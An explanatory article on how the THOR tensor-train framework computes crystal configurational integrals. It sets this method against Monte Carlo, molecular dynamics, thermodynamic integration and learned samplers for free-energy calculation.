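# How THOR uses tensor networks to compute the configurational integrals of crystals

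## The configurational integral and why a grid cannot compute it

THOR (Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation) is a computational framework from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of New Mexico for calculations with very many variables. It is best known for computing the configurational integrals of crystals. A configurational integral is taken over all possible positions of all the atoms, and the crystal's free energy, internal energy and pressure can be derived from it. Each atom adds three variables, so ordinary numerical integration becomes impractical beyond a handful of atoms. THOR instead writes the integrand as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays, one for each coordinate, that replaces a single array too large to store.

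Truong, Nebgen and colleagues posted the method as a preprint, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, on 27 May 2025. They published the paper in *Physical Review Materials* (volume 9, article 083802), on 27 August according to the reference in SciTechDaily. The laboratory's press release, *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025), followed on 15 September. Readers often mistake a second wave of press reports, in March 2026, for the paper's publication. In November 2026, Alexandrov and Petsev took up crystals of two elements in *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys*, because the 2025 method does not give reliable pressures for them.

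Boian Alexandrov led the original project at Los Alamos, and Duc Truong was the paper's first author. Dimiter Petsev, a chemical engineer in New Mexico, suggested the problem. According to the University of New Mexico (2025), Alexandrov was describing his group's numerical methods when Petsev thought the configurational integral would be a good test.

Los Alamos presents THOR as a framework for partial differential equations as well as integrals. Truong and Alexandrov had already applied tensor trains to neutron transport, which describes how neutrons travel and collide in a reactor or a particle beam. The laboratory announced that work in *Tensor network approach achieves record yottabyte compression solving neutron transport equations* (2024). The journal paper, *Tensor networks for solving the time-independent Boltzmann neutron transport equation*, reports a solution on a desktop computer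 7,500 times faster than with PARTISN, the laboratory's established code, with an error below 10⁻⁵. The internal Los Alamos project that funded the crystal work also supported *A Tensor Train-Based Isogeometric Solver for Large-Scale 3D Poisson Problems* (2025). Los Alamos says that the THOR project is available on GitHub but does not say whether the public code includes the part for crystals. Alexandrov and Petsev supply their Python code for the 2026 alloy method on request.

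The laboratory calls the framework "THOR AI", which can mislead because the integration is numerical linear algebra and involves no training. Machine learning is used only to describe the forces between atoms, and in the 2025 tests only for argon.

### From one integral to energy and pressure

Statistical mechanics derives the properties of a material from the behaviour of its atoms. For N identical atoms in a volume V, free to exchange heat with surroundings at temperature T, the central quantity is the canonical partition function, which J. Willard Gibbs introduced:

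Q = Z / (N! Λ³ᴺ), with Z = ∫ exp(−βU(q)) dq

Here q is the 3N coordinates of the atoms, U(q) is the potential energy of that arrangement, and β is 1/kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The exponential is the Boltzmann factor, the relative weight of an arrangement. An arrangement with energy kT higher than another has a weight smaller by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The configurational integral, Z, adds up these weights over all arrangements.

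Everything in Q except Z is easy to compute. Λ = h/√(2πmkT) is the thermal de Broglie wavelength, where h is Planck's constant and m is the mass of one atom. It comes from the integral over the atoms' momenta, which is easy to do by hand because the kinetic energy has the same simple form in every material. The factor N! corrects for counting arrangements as different when they differ only by swaps of identical atoms. Only Z depends on the forces between the atoms.

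The free energy is

F = −kT ln Q = −kT ln Z + kT ln(N! Λ³ᴺ)

and its second term requires no knowledge of the forces. F settles which of two crystal structures is stable at a given temperature and volume (at a given pressure, one compares F + PV instead). The entropy is −∂F/∂T.

To get the internal energy, differentiate with respect to β: E = −∂ ln Q/∂β. Since Λ grows as the square root of β, the factor Λ³ᴺ contributes 3N/(2β), which is the kinetic energy of the atoms, 3kT/2 for each. What remains comes from Z:

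E = 3N/(2β) − ∂ ln Z/∂β

Differentiating under the integral sign shows that the second part is the average of U over all arrangements, each counted with its Boltzmann weight. The pressure is simpler still, because neither N! nor Λ depends on the volume:

P = (1/β) ∂ ln Z/∂V

A gas with no forces between its atoms provides a quick check. U = 0, so each atom can be anywhere in the box and Z = Vᴺ. The formulas then give E = 3NkT/2 and the ideal gas law, P = NkT/V.

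Truong and colleagues compute both derivatives numerically. They calculate ln Z at two nearby values of β or V and divide the difference by the step, which they reduced until the results settled. An error in ln Z that is the same at both points cancels, but dividing by a small step magnifies an error that varies erratically from one point to the next, so a method can give a decent ln Z and a poor pressure.

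### What the integral takes for granted

The formula for Q is classical, so it leaves out zero-point motion, the quantum vibration that atoms have even at absolute zero. The approximation is good when kT is well above the energy quanta of the vibrations, and poor for light atoms or at low temperature. For example, a classical crystal with linear springs has a heat capacity of 3k per atom at every temperature, but the heat capacity of a real crystal falls to zero as it approaches absolute zero. Truong and colleagues checked their results against simulations that are also classical, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the classical approximation is accurate.

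The potential energy U is also an input. It comes from an interatomic potential, a formula or trained model that gives U for any arrangement of the atoms. Truong and colleagues used a tight-binding formula for copper, a neural network for argon and a modified embedded-atom formula for tin. In the press release, Truong called the method "a first-principles calculation". Materials scientists usually reserve that phrase for calculations that start from the quantum mechanics of the electrons. Here it fits only the step from U to the thermodynamics. Any error in the potential would carry over to Z, even if the integral were computed exactly.

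### A crystal as one deep well

So far nothing has been special to crystals. In a liquid the atoms wander, and Z collects contributions from a vast number of quite different arrangements. In a crystal well below its melting point each atom stays close to its own lattice site. In copper at room temperature, its typical displacement along any one axis is a few per cent of the distance to its nearest neighbour. The energy has a single deep minimum, with all atoms on their sites, and the Boltzmann factor has a single sharp peak there. (Strictly there are N! such minima, one for each way of assigning identical atoms to sites. They are all alike, so one can integrate over a single minimum and drop the N! from Q.)

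This suggests measuring positions from the lattice. Write x₀ for the lattice positions, u for the list of all 3N displacements and U₀ for the energy at the minimum. Near the minimum,

U(x₀ + u) = U₀ + ½ uᵀHu + higher terms

The linear term is zero because the forces vanish on the lattice sites. H is the Hessian, the 3N × 3N matrix of second derivatives of U, and it describes the stiffness of the effective springs between atoms. Its off-diagonal entries couple pairs of coordinates, so when one atom moves, the force on its neighbour changes.

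The eigenvectors of H are the normal modes, patterns in which many atoms move together. If the amplitudes of these modes are the coordinates y₁, y₂ and so on, the quadratic energy becomes a sum with no cross terms, ½ Σ λₖyₖ², where the eigenvalue λₖ is the stiffness of mode k. Three eigenvalues are zero because shifting the whole crystal rigidly does not change its energy. Alexandrov and Petsev remove those three motions, which leaves 3N − 3 modes.

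If the higher terms were absent, the problem would be over. The integral would split into one Gaussian integral for each mode:

Z = exp(−βU₀) × ∏ √(2πkT/λₖ)

up to a factor for the rigid shifts. The energy that follows from this is U₀ plus kT for each mode, half of it kinetic. The stiffnesses have dropped out entirely. In the pressure they have not:

P = −dU₀/dV − (kT/2) Σ d ln λₖ/dV

The sum runs over all modes and depends on how quickly the springs soften as the crystal expands. Pressure is therefore a much stricter test of any approximation to Z than energy is, since a method can get the stiffnesses badly wrong and still give nearly the right energy.

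The forces between atoms in a real crystal are not exactly linear in the atoms' displacements. The higher-order terms in the energy, called anharmonic terms, make the normal modes interact, and they matter more as the crystal gets hotter and the atoms move further from equilibrium. With these terms, Z no longer factors exactly into a product over the modes, and it is again an integral in about 3N dimensions with no closed form.

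### The cost of a grid

The textbook way to compute an integral without a closed form is to evaluate the integrand on a grid of points, multiply each value by a weight and add the results. With one variable, the grid has n points. With d variables, it contains every combination of the coordinate values, which makes nᵈ points. Each atom has three coordinates, so at ten points per coordinate, one atom takes a thousand evaluations, two atoms take a million and ten atoms take 10³⁰. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

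Truong and colleagues consider an example with 100 variables and 100 points for each, which requires 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ evaluations. They estimate that a teraflop computer, which does 10¹² operations a second, would take at least 2 × 10¹⁸⁸ seconds, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁷⁰ times the age of the universe. This estimate is too low for a crystal, because it allows about two operations for each grid point, while a single evaluation of U means going through every atom and its neighbours. A computer a million times faster would reduce the exponent only from 170 to 164.

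A hundred variables describe only 33 atoms. For copper and argon, Truong and colleagues used a block of 4 × 4 × 4 cubic unit cells with four atoms in each, or 256 atoms and 768 coordinates. For copper, that is a cube about 1.5 nanometres across, repeated periodically to imitate a larger crystal. Ten points for each coordinate would require 10⁷⁶⁸ evaluations. Even two points for each coordinate, far too few to resolve a peak, would require 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹. The values on the grid form a tensor, an array with one index for each coordinate, and no computer could store a tensor this large.

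The count nᵈ applies to any integrand, but the Boltzmann factor of a crystal is far from an arbitrary function. If it were a product of 768 functions of one coordinate each, the integral would be a product of 768 one-dimensional integrals, and ten points for each would take 7,680 evaluations in total. The Boltzmann factor of a crystal with linear springs has exactly this form when the coordinates are its normal modes. That of a real crystal does not quite have this form in any coordinates, and the case for tensor trains depends on the departure being small enough to describe with few parameters.

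Choosing points at random over the same region, instead of on a grid, does not help by itself. Even if arrangements of appreciable weight filled half the range of each of the 768 coordinates, the chance of a random point falling in the right half of every range would be about one in 10²³¹. Nearly every point would put some pair of atoms almost on top of each other, making the Boltzmann factor practically zero. Simulations, the usual way around the problem, therefore mostly sample arrangements that the atoms are likely to adopt.

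## How Monte Carlo and molecular dynamics get round the integral

Two kinds of simulation generate such arrangements. Monte Carlo (MC) draws them at random, each with a probability proportional to its Boltzmann factor. Molecular dynamics (MD) follows the atoms as they move and records the arrangements they pass through. Both methods give the energy and the pressure as simple averages, but not Z, so finding a free energy takes a series of runs. A direct calculation of Z could avoid them.

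### The Metropolis step

Nicholas Metropolis, Arianna and Marshall Rosenbluth, and Augusta and Edward Teller published the classic Monte Carlo rule in 1953. The simulation starts from some arrangement q and repeats four steps:

1. Pick an atom at random and shift it by a small random amount, which gives a trial arrangement q′.
2. Compute the energy change ΔU = U(q′) − U(q). With short-range forces, this involves only the atoms near the one that moved.
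3. If ΔU is zero or negative, accept the trial. Otherwise accept it with probability exp(−βΔU).
4. Add the current arrangement to the running averages. After a rejection, this means counting the old arrangement again.

The simulation accepts 37% of moves that raise the energy by kT and 0.7% of those that raise it by 5kT. It therefore stays mostly among arrangements with significant weight but can climb out of small dips in the energy.

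To see why the rule gives the right frequencies, write p(q) = exp(−βU(q))/Z for the probability that an arrangement should have. The frequencies stay at these values if, for every pair of arrangements, moves from q to q′ are as common as moves from q′ to q. With a(q→q′) for the acceptance probability, this condition is

p(q) a(q→q′) = p(q′) a(q′→q)

and therefore

a(q→q′) / a(q′→q) = p(q′)/p(q) = exp(−βΔU)

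Both probabilities contain the factor 1/Z, so it cancels. The Metropolis rule meets the condition because it accepts the uphill move with probability exp(−βΔU) and the reverse move with probability 1. The simulation can therefore run without a value for Z, but for the same reason the acceptance rule contains no information about Z.

After M steps, the average of any quantity A is the sum of its recorded values divided by M. This approximates

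⟨A⟩ = ∫ A(q) exp(−βU(q)) dq / Z

which is a ratio of two integrals, each of them hopeless on a grid. Energy and pressure both have this form, since they come from derivatives of ln Z. For the pressure, one measures positions as fractions of the box, so that a change of volume stretches the whole arrangement. The result is

P = NkT/V − ⟨∂U/∂V⟩

where the derivative describes how the energy of an arrangement changes under that stretching. Any single arrangement supplies a value for it. The free energy needs ln Z itself, which is not a ratio of this kind.

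Schebek, He and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Assessing generative modeling approaches for free energy estimates in condensed matter*, that the partition function cannot be expressed as an ensemble average. This is not strictly true, because if U is finite everywhere, the average of exp(+βU) equals Vᴺ/Z. But nearly all of that average comes from arrangements with atoms almost on top of each other, which a simulation of any practical length never visits.

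### A molecular dynamics run

Molecular dynamics replaces the random moves with Newton's equations. The program computes the force on every atom, which is minus the gradient of U, uses it to update the velocities and positions over a short time step, and then repeats the process. The step has to be a small fraction of the shortest vibration period in the material, or the errors build up and the atoms fly apart. For most solids this means about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s).

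Newton's equations alone conserve the total energy, whereas the canonical partition function describes a crystal at fixed temperature. A thermostat corrects for this. The Nosé–Hoover thermostat, for example, adds a friction coefficient that changes as the atoms move. It rises when the atoms have too much kinetic energy, which slows them, and falls below zero when they have too little, which speeds them up. If the run explores all the accessible arrangements, each appears in proportion to its Boltzmann weight, and an average over time equals the average over arrangements. This condition matters for crystals because the basic Nosé–Hoover thermostat is known to fail it for a single harmonic oscillator.

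The first part of a run still depends on the artificial starting arrangement, usually a perfect lattice, so one discards it. The rest gives E as the average of U plus the kinetic energy, and P from the formula above. Truong and colleagues checked their results for copper and argon this way, using a Nosé–Hoover thermostat and 20,000 steps of 0.2 femtoseconds. This is a short run of 4 picoseconds, which covers about thirty periods of copper's fastest vibrations and far fewer of the slower ones.

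### Noise, correlation and the size of the cell

If M samples are independent, the error of their average is about σ/√M, where σ is the spread of the individual values. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. The error shrinks at this rate whatever the number of atoms, which is how simulation avoids the curse of dimensionality.

Successive steps of a simulation, however, are far from independent. In the ice and Lennard-Jones crystals that Schebek and colleagues simulated (the Lennard-Jones potential is a simple formula for atoms such as argon), MD took around 1,000 steps to produce an arrangement uncorrelated with the last, so a run of 100,000 steps contains about 100 independent samples. In a block of 256 atoms joined by linear springs, the potential energy fluctuates by about 20 kT, or 2 meV per atom at 300 K. Averaging 100 samples therefore gives the mean energy with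 a standard error of about 0.2 meV per atom. Reducing the error to 0.02 meV per atom would take 10,000 samples, or about ten million steps.

The number of independent samples is itself an estimate. A common method, due to Flyvbjerg and Petersen, cuts the run into blocks and measures how much the block averages vary. The estimated error levels off as the blocks become longer than the correlation time. *Robust Automated Truncation Point Selection for Molecular Simulations* argues for computing the correlations between successive samples directly. That requires choosing where to cut off the sum of correlations, and the paper points out that this choice is closely related to choosing a block size.

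Correlation is worst when the atoms have to cross an energy barrier. A simulation can stay in one energy minimum for its whole length and give the wrong average with a small estimated error. Less obvious errors can come from the simulation settings. For a 128-atom nickel–aluminium cell at 800 K, Alexandrov and Petsev found that two series of simulations, which should have given the same free energy, differed by 15 meV per cell. They tested their procedure on a harmonic crystal with a known answer and traced the difference to a thermostat option that resets the total momentum to zero and to the use of a fixed trajectory length. After they corrected both, the two series differed by 1.8 ± 3.8 meV.

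Simulated crystals are also far too small. Periodic boundaries remove the surfaces, because an atom that leaves through one face of the cell re-enters through the opposite one. But a small cell still leaves out vibrations with wavelengths longer than itself. *Finite-size corrections to the free energy of crystalline solids* examined cells of 216 to 12,096 particles and gives the leading correction to the free energy per atom as kT ln N/N for a harmonic crystal of N atoms. For 256 atoms at 300 K, this is 0.56 meV per atom. After a correction for the fixed centre of mass, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/N. In *Automated free energy calculation from atomistic simulations*, Menon, Lysogorskiy and colleagues (2021) simulated iron at 1,000 K in cells of 128 to 16,000 atoms and found that 3,000 atoms gave the free energy to within 0.01 meV per atom. Alexandrov and Petsev used up to 65,536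 atoms in their reference runs.

### Free energy as a sum of averages

Simulation can still give a difference between two free energies. Suppose one crystal has potential energy U₀ and a known free energy, and another has potential energy U₁. Mix the two:

U_λ = (1 − λ)U₀ + λU₁

The coupling λ runs from 0 to 1, and each value defines an artificial crystal with its own configurational integral. Differentiating F = −kT ln Z with respect to λ produces a ratio again:

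dF/dλ = ⟨U₁ − U₀⟩_λ

The right-hand side is an average over a simulation that runs with the mixed potential. Integrating it from λ = 0 to λ = 1 gives F₁ − F₀. This is thermodynamic integration, which John Kirkwood introduced in 1935. It replaces an integral in 3N dimensions with a one-dimensional integral over λ, but requires a separate simulation for every value of λ.

One atom on a spring whose stiffness rises from k₀ to 4k₀ provides a simple test of thermodynamic integration. The configurational integral of an oscillator with stiffness κ is √(2πkT/κ), so it falls by half, and the exact change in free energy is kT ln 2 ≈ 0.693 kT. Thermodynamic integration gives the same result. The mixed spring has stiffness k₀(1 + 3λ), the energy difference U₁ − U₀ is (3/2)k₀x², and the mean of x² is kT divided by the mixed spring's stiffness.

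| Coupling λ | Stiffness | Mean of x² | Integrand ⟨U₁ − U₀⟩ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | k₀ | kT/k₀ | 1.5 kT |
| 1/2 | 2.5k₀ | 0.4 kT/k₀ | 0.6 kT |
| 1 | 4k₀ | 0.25 kT/k₀ | 0.375 kT |

Simpson's rule adds the two end values to four times the middle value and divides by six, which gives 0.7125 kT. The three averages are exact here, with no sampling error, so the error of 0.019 kT comes from using too few points for a curve this steep. Five points give 0.6958 kT.

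A crystal has three coordinates for each atom, so if every coordinate carried an error of 0.019 kT, the total would be 0.058 kT per atom, or 1.5 meV at room temperature. By comparison, the two crystal structures of ice in the benchmark by Schebek and colleagues differ in free energy by only 0.0074 kT per particle, and the two Lennard-Jones structures by 0.0053 kT. Some of the error would cancel between two similar crystals, but there is no guarantee that much of it would.

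Why not skip the intermediate values and jump straight from U₀ to U₁? There is an exact formula for this, called free energy perturbation:

F₁ − F₀ = −kT ln ⟨exp(−β(U₁ − U₀))⟩₀

The average uses samples of the first crystal only, and their weights are very unequal. For the single oscillator, this reduces the effective number of samples to about 66% of the actual number. For 768 such oscillators, one for each coordinate of a 256-atom crystal, the fraction is 0.66 to the power of 768, or about 10⁻¹³⁸. The two crystals then have almost no likely arrangements in common, and intermediate values of λ are needed to provide the overlap.

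### Starting from an Einstein crystal

Thermodynamic integration needs a starting point with a known free energy. For solids, Daan Frenkel and Anthony Ladd proposed the Einstein crystal in 1984, and according to *Determination of phase diagrams via computer simulation* (2009), theirs has been the standard method since. In an Einstein crystal, each atom sits on its own spring, attached to its lattice site, and feels no force from any other atom. The configurational integral splits into 3N Gaussians, so the free energy is

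F_E = 3NkT ln(ħω/kT)

where ω = √(κ/m) is the frequency of an atom of mass m on a spring of stiffness κ, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

The calculation then gradually switches off the springs and switches on the real forces. The more closely the Einstein crystal resembles the real one, the less the integrand varies with λ and the fewer values of λ the integral needs. A short simulation of the real crystal therefore first measures how far the atoms move from their sites. Setting κ = 3kT/⟨|Δr|²⟩, where Δr is an atom's displacement from its site, gives the atoms of the Einstein crystal the same mean-square displacement. The match cannot be perfect, because independent springs leave out the coupling between neighbours. The integral over λ accounts for both this coupling and the anharmonic terms.

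Near λ = 1, the springs are too weak to hold the crystal in place, so it can drift as a whole and make the averages converge badly. Frenkel and Ladd therefore held the centre of mass fixed and added a correction for this constraint. A later variant, the Einstein molecule approach, fixes the position of one particle instead and gives identical free energies.

Running a separate simulation at each λ wastes effort on settling down again every time. The modern alternative changes λ continuously during one run and adds up the work done on the crystal. If the change took forever, the work would equal the difference in free energy. At finite speed some of it turns into heat, so the forward run gives too large a value. Running the process backwards costs about the same amount of heat, as long as the switching is slow enough, and half the difference between the forward and backward work cancels it:

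ΔF = ½(W_forward − W_backward)

Half their sum gives the heat, which is a check on whether the run was slow enough. For 6,750 iron atoms at 1,000 K, Menon and colleagues reached a precision of 0.1 meV per atom with a 50-picosecond switch.

### Calphy and the temperature sweep

Menon and colleagues automated these steps in Calphy, a Python program that runs its simulations with the MD code LAMMPS. Truong and colleagues used Calphy for their reference calculation on tin. The program finds the crystal's volume at the chosen pressure, measures the atoms' displacements, sets the springs, and switches forwards and backwards, usually in several independent runs. This gives the free energy at one temperature.

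To reach other temperatures, Calphy uses a trick called reversible scaling. The Boltzmann factor depends on U and T only through U/kT, so multiplying U by λ at a fixed temperature Tᵢ has the same effect on Z as leaving U alone and changing the temperature to Tᵢ/λ. Halving all the forces is equivalent to doubling the temperature. The program can therefore keep its thermostat at Tᵢ and slowly scale the forces, which sweeps the crystal through a whole range of temperatures. At constant volume, the free energy at the final temperature T_f follows from

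F(T_f)/T_f = F(Tᵢ)/Tᵢ + W/Tᵢ − (3/2)Nk ln(T_f/Tᵢ)

where W is the integral of ⟨U⟩ over λ from 1 to Tᵢ/T_f, and the last term accounts for the kinetic energy. At constant pressure, the program scales the pressure together with the forces. One sweep in each direction gives the free energy as a continuous curve. *Nonequilibrium free-energy calculation of phase-boundaries using LAMMPS* (2021) describes a similar procedure, along with one that sweeps the pressure at fixed temperature.

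The transition between two phases occurs where their free-energy curves cross. Using a published potential for titanium, Menon and colleagues found that the low-temperature structure changes to the high-temperature one at 1,150 K, and that the high-temperature structure melts at 1,913 K. Earlier calculations with the same potential but different methods gave 1,150 to 1,152 K and 1,918 K. Changing the potential affects the results much more than changing the method. Menon and colleagues also computed the melting point of silicon with five published potentials. One gave 1,678 K, close to the experimental value of 1,687 K, but the others ranged from below 1,400 K to above 2,000 K.

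When a potential is slow to compute, it helps to start from a faster potential instead of the Einstein crystal. To get the free energy of copper with an accurate but slow potential, Menon and colleagues first computed it with a potential about a hundred times faster, then switched to the slow one. Because the two potentials describe nearly the same crystal, this switch wasted at most a tenth as much energy as heat as a switch from the Einstein crystal, and it needed only 10 picoseconds of simulation with the slow potential instead of 50.

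### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Frenkel–Ladd switching followed by a temperature sweep is still routine. *A thermodynamic correction layer for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) uses Calphy for the melting of titanium and zirconium. It allows 25 picoseconds for equilibration, 50 for the switch in each direction, and 50 in each direction for every 150 K of the sweep, so a 600 K sweep takes 200 picoseconds each way.

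Most experiments take place at fixed pressure, where the relevant quantity is the Gibbs free energy, G = F + PV. The conventional method computes F in a rigid cell, then converts it to G using a histogram of the cell's volumes from a constant-pressure run. This neglects changes in the cell's shape. *A Novel NPT Thermodynamic Integration Scheme to Derive Rigorous Gibbs Free Energies* (De Witte, Braeckevelt and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion by changing the reference crystal. It adds the nine components of the cell's edge vectors to the 3N atomic coordinates and builds a harmonic reference from a Hessian with 3N + 9 rows. The Gibbs free energy of this reference has a closed formula, and a single integration over λ at constant pressure then gives the Gibbs free energy of the real crystal.

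For three forms of ice, the old and new schemes agreed to within 0.34 meV per molecule. They differed for caesium lead iodide, a candidate material for solar cells. Its black phase has six equally favourable cell shapes, each with one angle tilted to 87° or 93°, and the average of the six is a shape that the crystal rarely adopts at low temperature. The volume histogram does not reveal these separate shapes. Even so, De Witte and colleagues call the gain in accuracy modest and consider the old scheme sufficient for many purposes. Their test cell had only 40 atoms, and because the old scheme's error does not grow with the cell, the error per atom would be smaller in a larger cell. The two schemes need similar amounts of computation. To find a single free energy of ice, at one temperature and pressure, the new scheme took a million steps (100,000 at each of ten values of λ), and the old scheme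 took 1.1 million.

A more radical saving is to drop the dynamics. At the American Physical Society's 2026 meeting, Meitz, Castellano and colleagues, in *Stochastic Sampling for Quantum-Anharmonic Property Prediction in Solids*, presented a method that draws arrangements from a harmonic crystal. The distribution is Gaussian, so every sample is independent of the last. The difference W between the real and the harmonic energy then enters through a cumulant expansion, which begins

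F = F_harmonic + ⟨W⟩ − (⟨W²⟩ − ⟨W⟩²)/2kT + …

with all averages over the harmonic crystal. The method can include zero-point motion, which classical thermodynamic integration leaves out. Meitz and colleagues checked it against thermodynamic integration for argon and for more complex materials.

Such an expansion works only if the reference is close to the real system. For the oscillator, if the stiffness rises by 10%, the first two corrections give 0.0475 kT, and the exact value is 0.0477 kT. If the stiffness rises fourfold, they give 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75 kT, but the exact value is +0.693 kT, and adding more terms increases the error.

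### Learned samplers

Machine learning offers another way to move between two crystals whose likely arrangements barely overlap. A Boltzmann generator is a neural network that turns each sample of a simple distribution into a plausible arrangement of the real material. For crystals, the simple distribution is usually an Einstein crystal. The transformation is invertible, so one can calculate how much it stretches or squeezes the space around each sample. This change in volume and the energies before and after the transformation determine the sample's weight, and the average weight is the ratio of the two configurational integrals. In principle the free energy is exact even if the network is poor, but most samples then have negligible weight.

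Schebek and colleagues compared three such methods on ice and Lennard-Jones crystals of 64 to 256 particles. With enough training, all three could match the reference free energies of ice to well within 0.001 kT per particle. For 216 particles of cubic ice, the two methods based on an invertible map kept the equivalent of 17 to 20% of their samples, and for Lennard-Jones crystals at most 4%. Both figures are far higher than an untrained jump would give. However, a conventional series of simulations took only a few hours, whereas training took about a day on one graphics processor for two of the methods and three days on four processors for the third. The learned methods often need fewer energy evaluations, so they could be faster for potentials where those evaluations take up most of the computing time.

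The other obstacle is system size. Schebek and colleagues judged that the methods were not yet fully applicable to systems of more than a few hundred particles. In *Boltzmann Generators for Condensed Matter via Riemannian Flow Matching*, Hoffmann, Schebek and colleagues (2026) trained a Boltzmann generator on 1,000 particles of ice and kept just over 3% of the samples. Their network learns from arrangements produced by a conventional simulation, so it does not replace the simulation.

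Blessing, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, removed that requirement. Their sampler learns from the energies and forces of arrangements it generates itself, and it chooses the element on each lattice site, the atoms' displacements and the cell volume. For copper–silver and nickel–chromium alloys, it needed about a thousand times fewer energy evaluations than the reference Monte Carlo runs, even counting those used in training. Disordered alloys like these are hard for every method that assumes a known atom on every site. Calphy, for instance, omits the entropy of mixing in solids.

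Nam, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Thermodynamic Interatomic Potentials for Crystalline Materials*, trained a model that needs no sampling when it is used. It takes a crystal structure and predicts its Gibbs free energy as a function of temperature and pressure in about 0.1 seconds, compared with some 10,000 seconds for a switching simulation. The training data include roughly 95,000 results from MD simulations that use Einstein crystals as the starting point. The median error of 10.3 meV per atom is small enough for screening thousands of candidate materials, but it is about a hundred times larger than the uncertainty Menon and colleagues reached for iron.

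### Liquids, melting, defects and diffusion

Simulation takes a lot of computation, but it does not require the atoms to stay near one set of lattice sites. Many of the processes that materials scientists study involve atoms moving away from those sites.

A liquid has no sites to attach springs to, and the path to it from an ideal gas, whose free energy is known, can cross the boiling transition, where the averages jump. Calphy instead starts from the Uhlenbeck–Ford model, an artificial fluid of softly repelling particles with a known free energy and no other stable phase. With free energies for both solid and liquid, it can locate the melting point. It also monitors the local order around the atoms during a sweep, since a superheated crystal may melt partway through and ruin the calculation. The integral over a single crystal's peak can supply only the solid's free energy, not the liquid's.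 Alexandrov and Petsev exclude melting and other phase transitions from their 2026 method, as well as defects that strongly shift the atoms around them.

In principle, simulation has no such difficulty with defects. *Free energy of grain boundary phases* (2018) applies Frenkel–Ladd switching to the interface between two differently oriented copper crystals, where the atoms can take more than one arrangement. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) cites a learned sampler that gave the energy needed to remove one atom from silicon. The black phase of caesium lead iodide is difficult even without defects, because at 600 K it keeps hopping between its six tilted shapes. Its Boltzmann factor therefore has several peaks, and a calculation built around one of them would miss the rest.

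The configurational integral Z does not involve time, so it cannot give rates of diffusion. The moves in a Metropolis simulation do not follow the real motion of atoms, so the number of steps does not measure how fast the atoms move. Molecular dynamics does follow this motion, and can therefore be used to calculate diffusion. For example, *A Residence-Time Approach for Determining Position-Dependent Diffusivities from Biased Molecular Simulations* derives diffusion rates from how long particles stay in each region of a simulated system.

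## Tensor trains: turning one huge sum into many small ones

Simulations avoid the grid of nᵈ points but do not give Z. A tensor train keeps the grid and stores its values in compressed form, from which Z can be computed directly. The method extends a familiar fact about matrices from two variables to many.

### Two variables and a matrix

Take a function f(x, y) on a grid with n points for each variable. Its values form a matrix with one row for each x and one column for each y. If f is a product g(x)h(y), all the rows are multiples of each other, so the matrix has rank 1. Storing g and h takes 2n numbers instead of n², and the weighted sum over the grid splits into two short sums:

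Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ g(xᵢ) h(yⱼ) = (Σᵢ wᵢ g(xᵢ)) × (Σⱼ wⱼ h(yⱼ))

Here the w are the weights of the quadrature rule, the one-dimensional integration formula.

Most functions are not products, but they can be written as sums of products:

f(x, y) = σ₁g₁(x)h₁(y) + σ₂g₂(x)h₂(y) + …

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of terms that reproduces it exactly. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such a sum and orders the terms by size, largest first. The functions gₖ have unit length and are mutually orthogonal, as are the hₖ, and the coefficients σₖ are the singular values. Stopping after r terms gives the best approximation of rank r, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out.

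For example, consider two atoms that move along a line. A spring of stiffness k ties each to its own site, and a spring of stiffness k′ joins them. In suitable units the Boltzmann factor is

f(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2 + cxy), with c = k′/(k + k′)

Mehler's formula, a nineteenth-century identity for Hermite polynomials, gives its singular values exactly. Each is smaller than the last by the same factor t, where

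c = 2t/(1 + t²)

The relative error after r terms is therefore tʳ. If all three springs are equally stiff, c = 0.5 and t = 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268.

| Coupling c | Factor t | Error with one term | Terms for an error below 10⁻⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 5% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 27% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.627 | 63% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.868 | 87% | 65 |

One term is exact if there is no joining spring. Adding the joining spring makes the exact rank infinite, but a few terms are enough unless that spring is much stiffer than the others.

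The integral converges faster than the function because every second term is an odd function of x times an odd function of y, which integrates to zero. For c = 0.5, the first term gives 96.3% of the integral, the first three give 99.8%, and the first five give 99.99%.

### From a matrix to a train

With d variables, the values on the grid form a tensor F(i₁, …, i_d). To apply the same method, treat i₁ as the row index and all the other indices together as one long column index. The SVD of this matrix separates i₁ from the rest in r₁ terms. The part that depends on the other variables now carries an extra label, α₁, for the number of the term. Next, combine α₁ and i₂ into a row index and separate them from i₃ onwards, and continue in this way to the end. Each step leaves behind a small array with three indices, called a core. For a fixed value of iₖ, the core is just a matrix Gₖ(iₖ) with rₖ₋₁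 rows and rₖ columns, and

F(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) = G₁(i₁) G₂(i₂) ⋯ G_d(i_d)

The first factor is a row vector and the last is a column vector, so the product is a single number. In *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, Oseledets (2011) named the format after its diagram, in which the cores look like carriages and the shared labels like the links between them. Physicists already knew the format as a matrix product state.

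The function x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d makes a good small example. Its first core is the row (x₁, 1), its last core is the column (1, x_d), and each core in between is the matrix

| | |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| xₖ | 1 |

Multiplying the row (x₁, 1) by the matrix for x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂, 1). Each further matrix adds its variable to the running total. The links have size 2 no matter how many variables there are.

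The sizes rₖ are the TT ranks. The kth unfolding of the tensor is a matrix containing all its entries, with the first k indices labeling the rows and the others labeling the columns. Oseledets proved that the rank of this matrix is the smallest rₖ that reproduces the tensor exactly, and that a single train can achieve the minimum at every link. A TT rank therefore measures how strongly the variables to the left of a link are coupled to those on its right.

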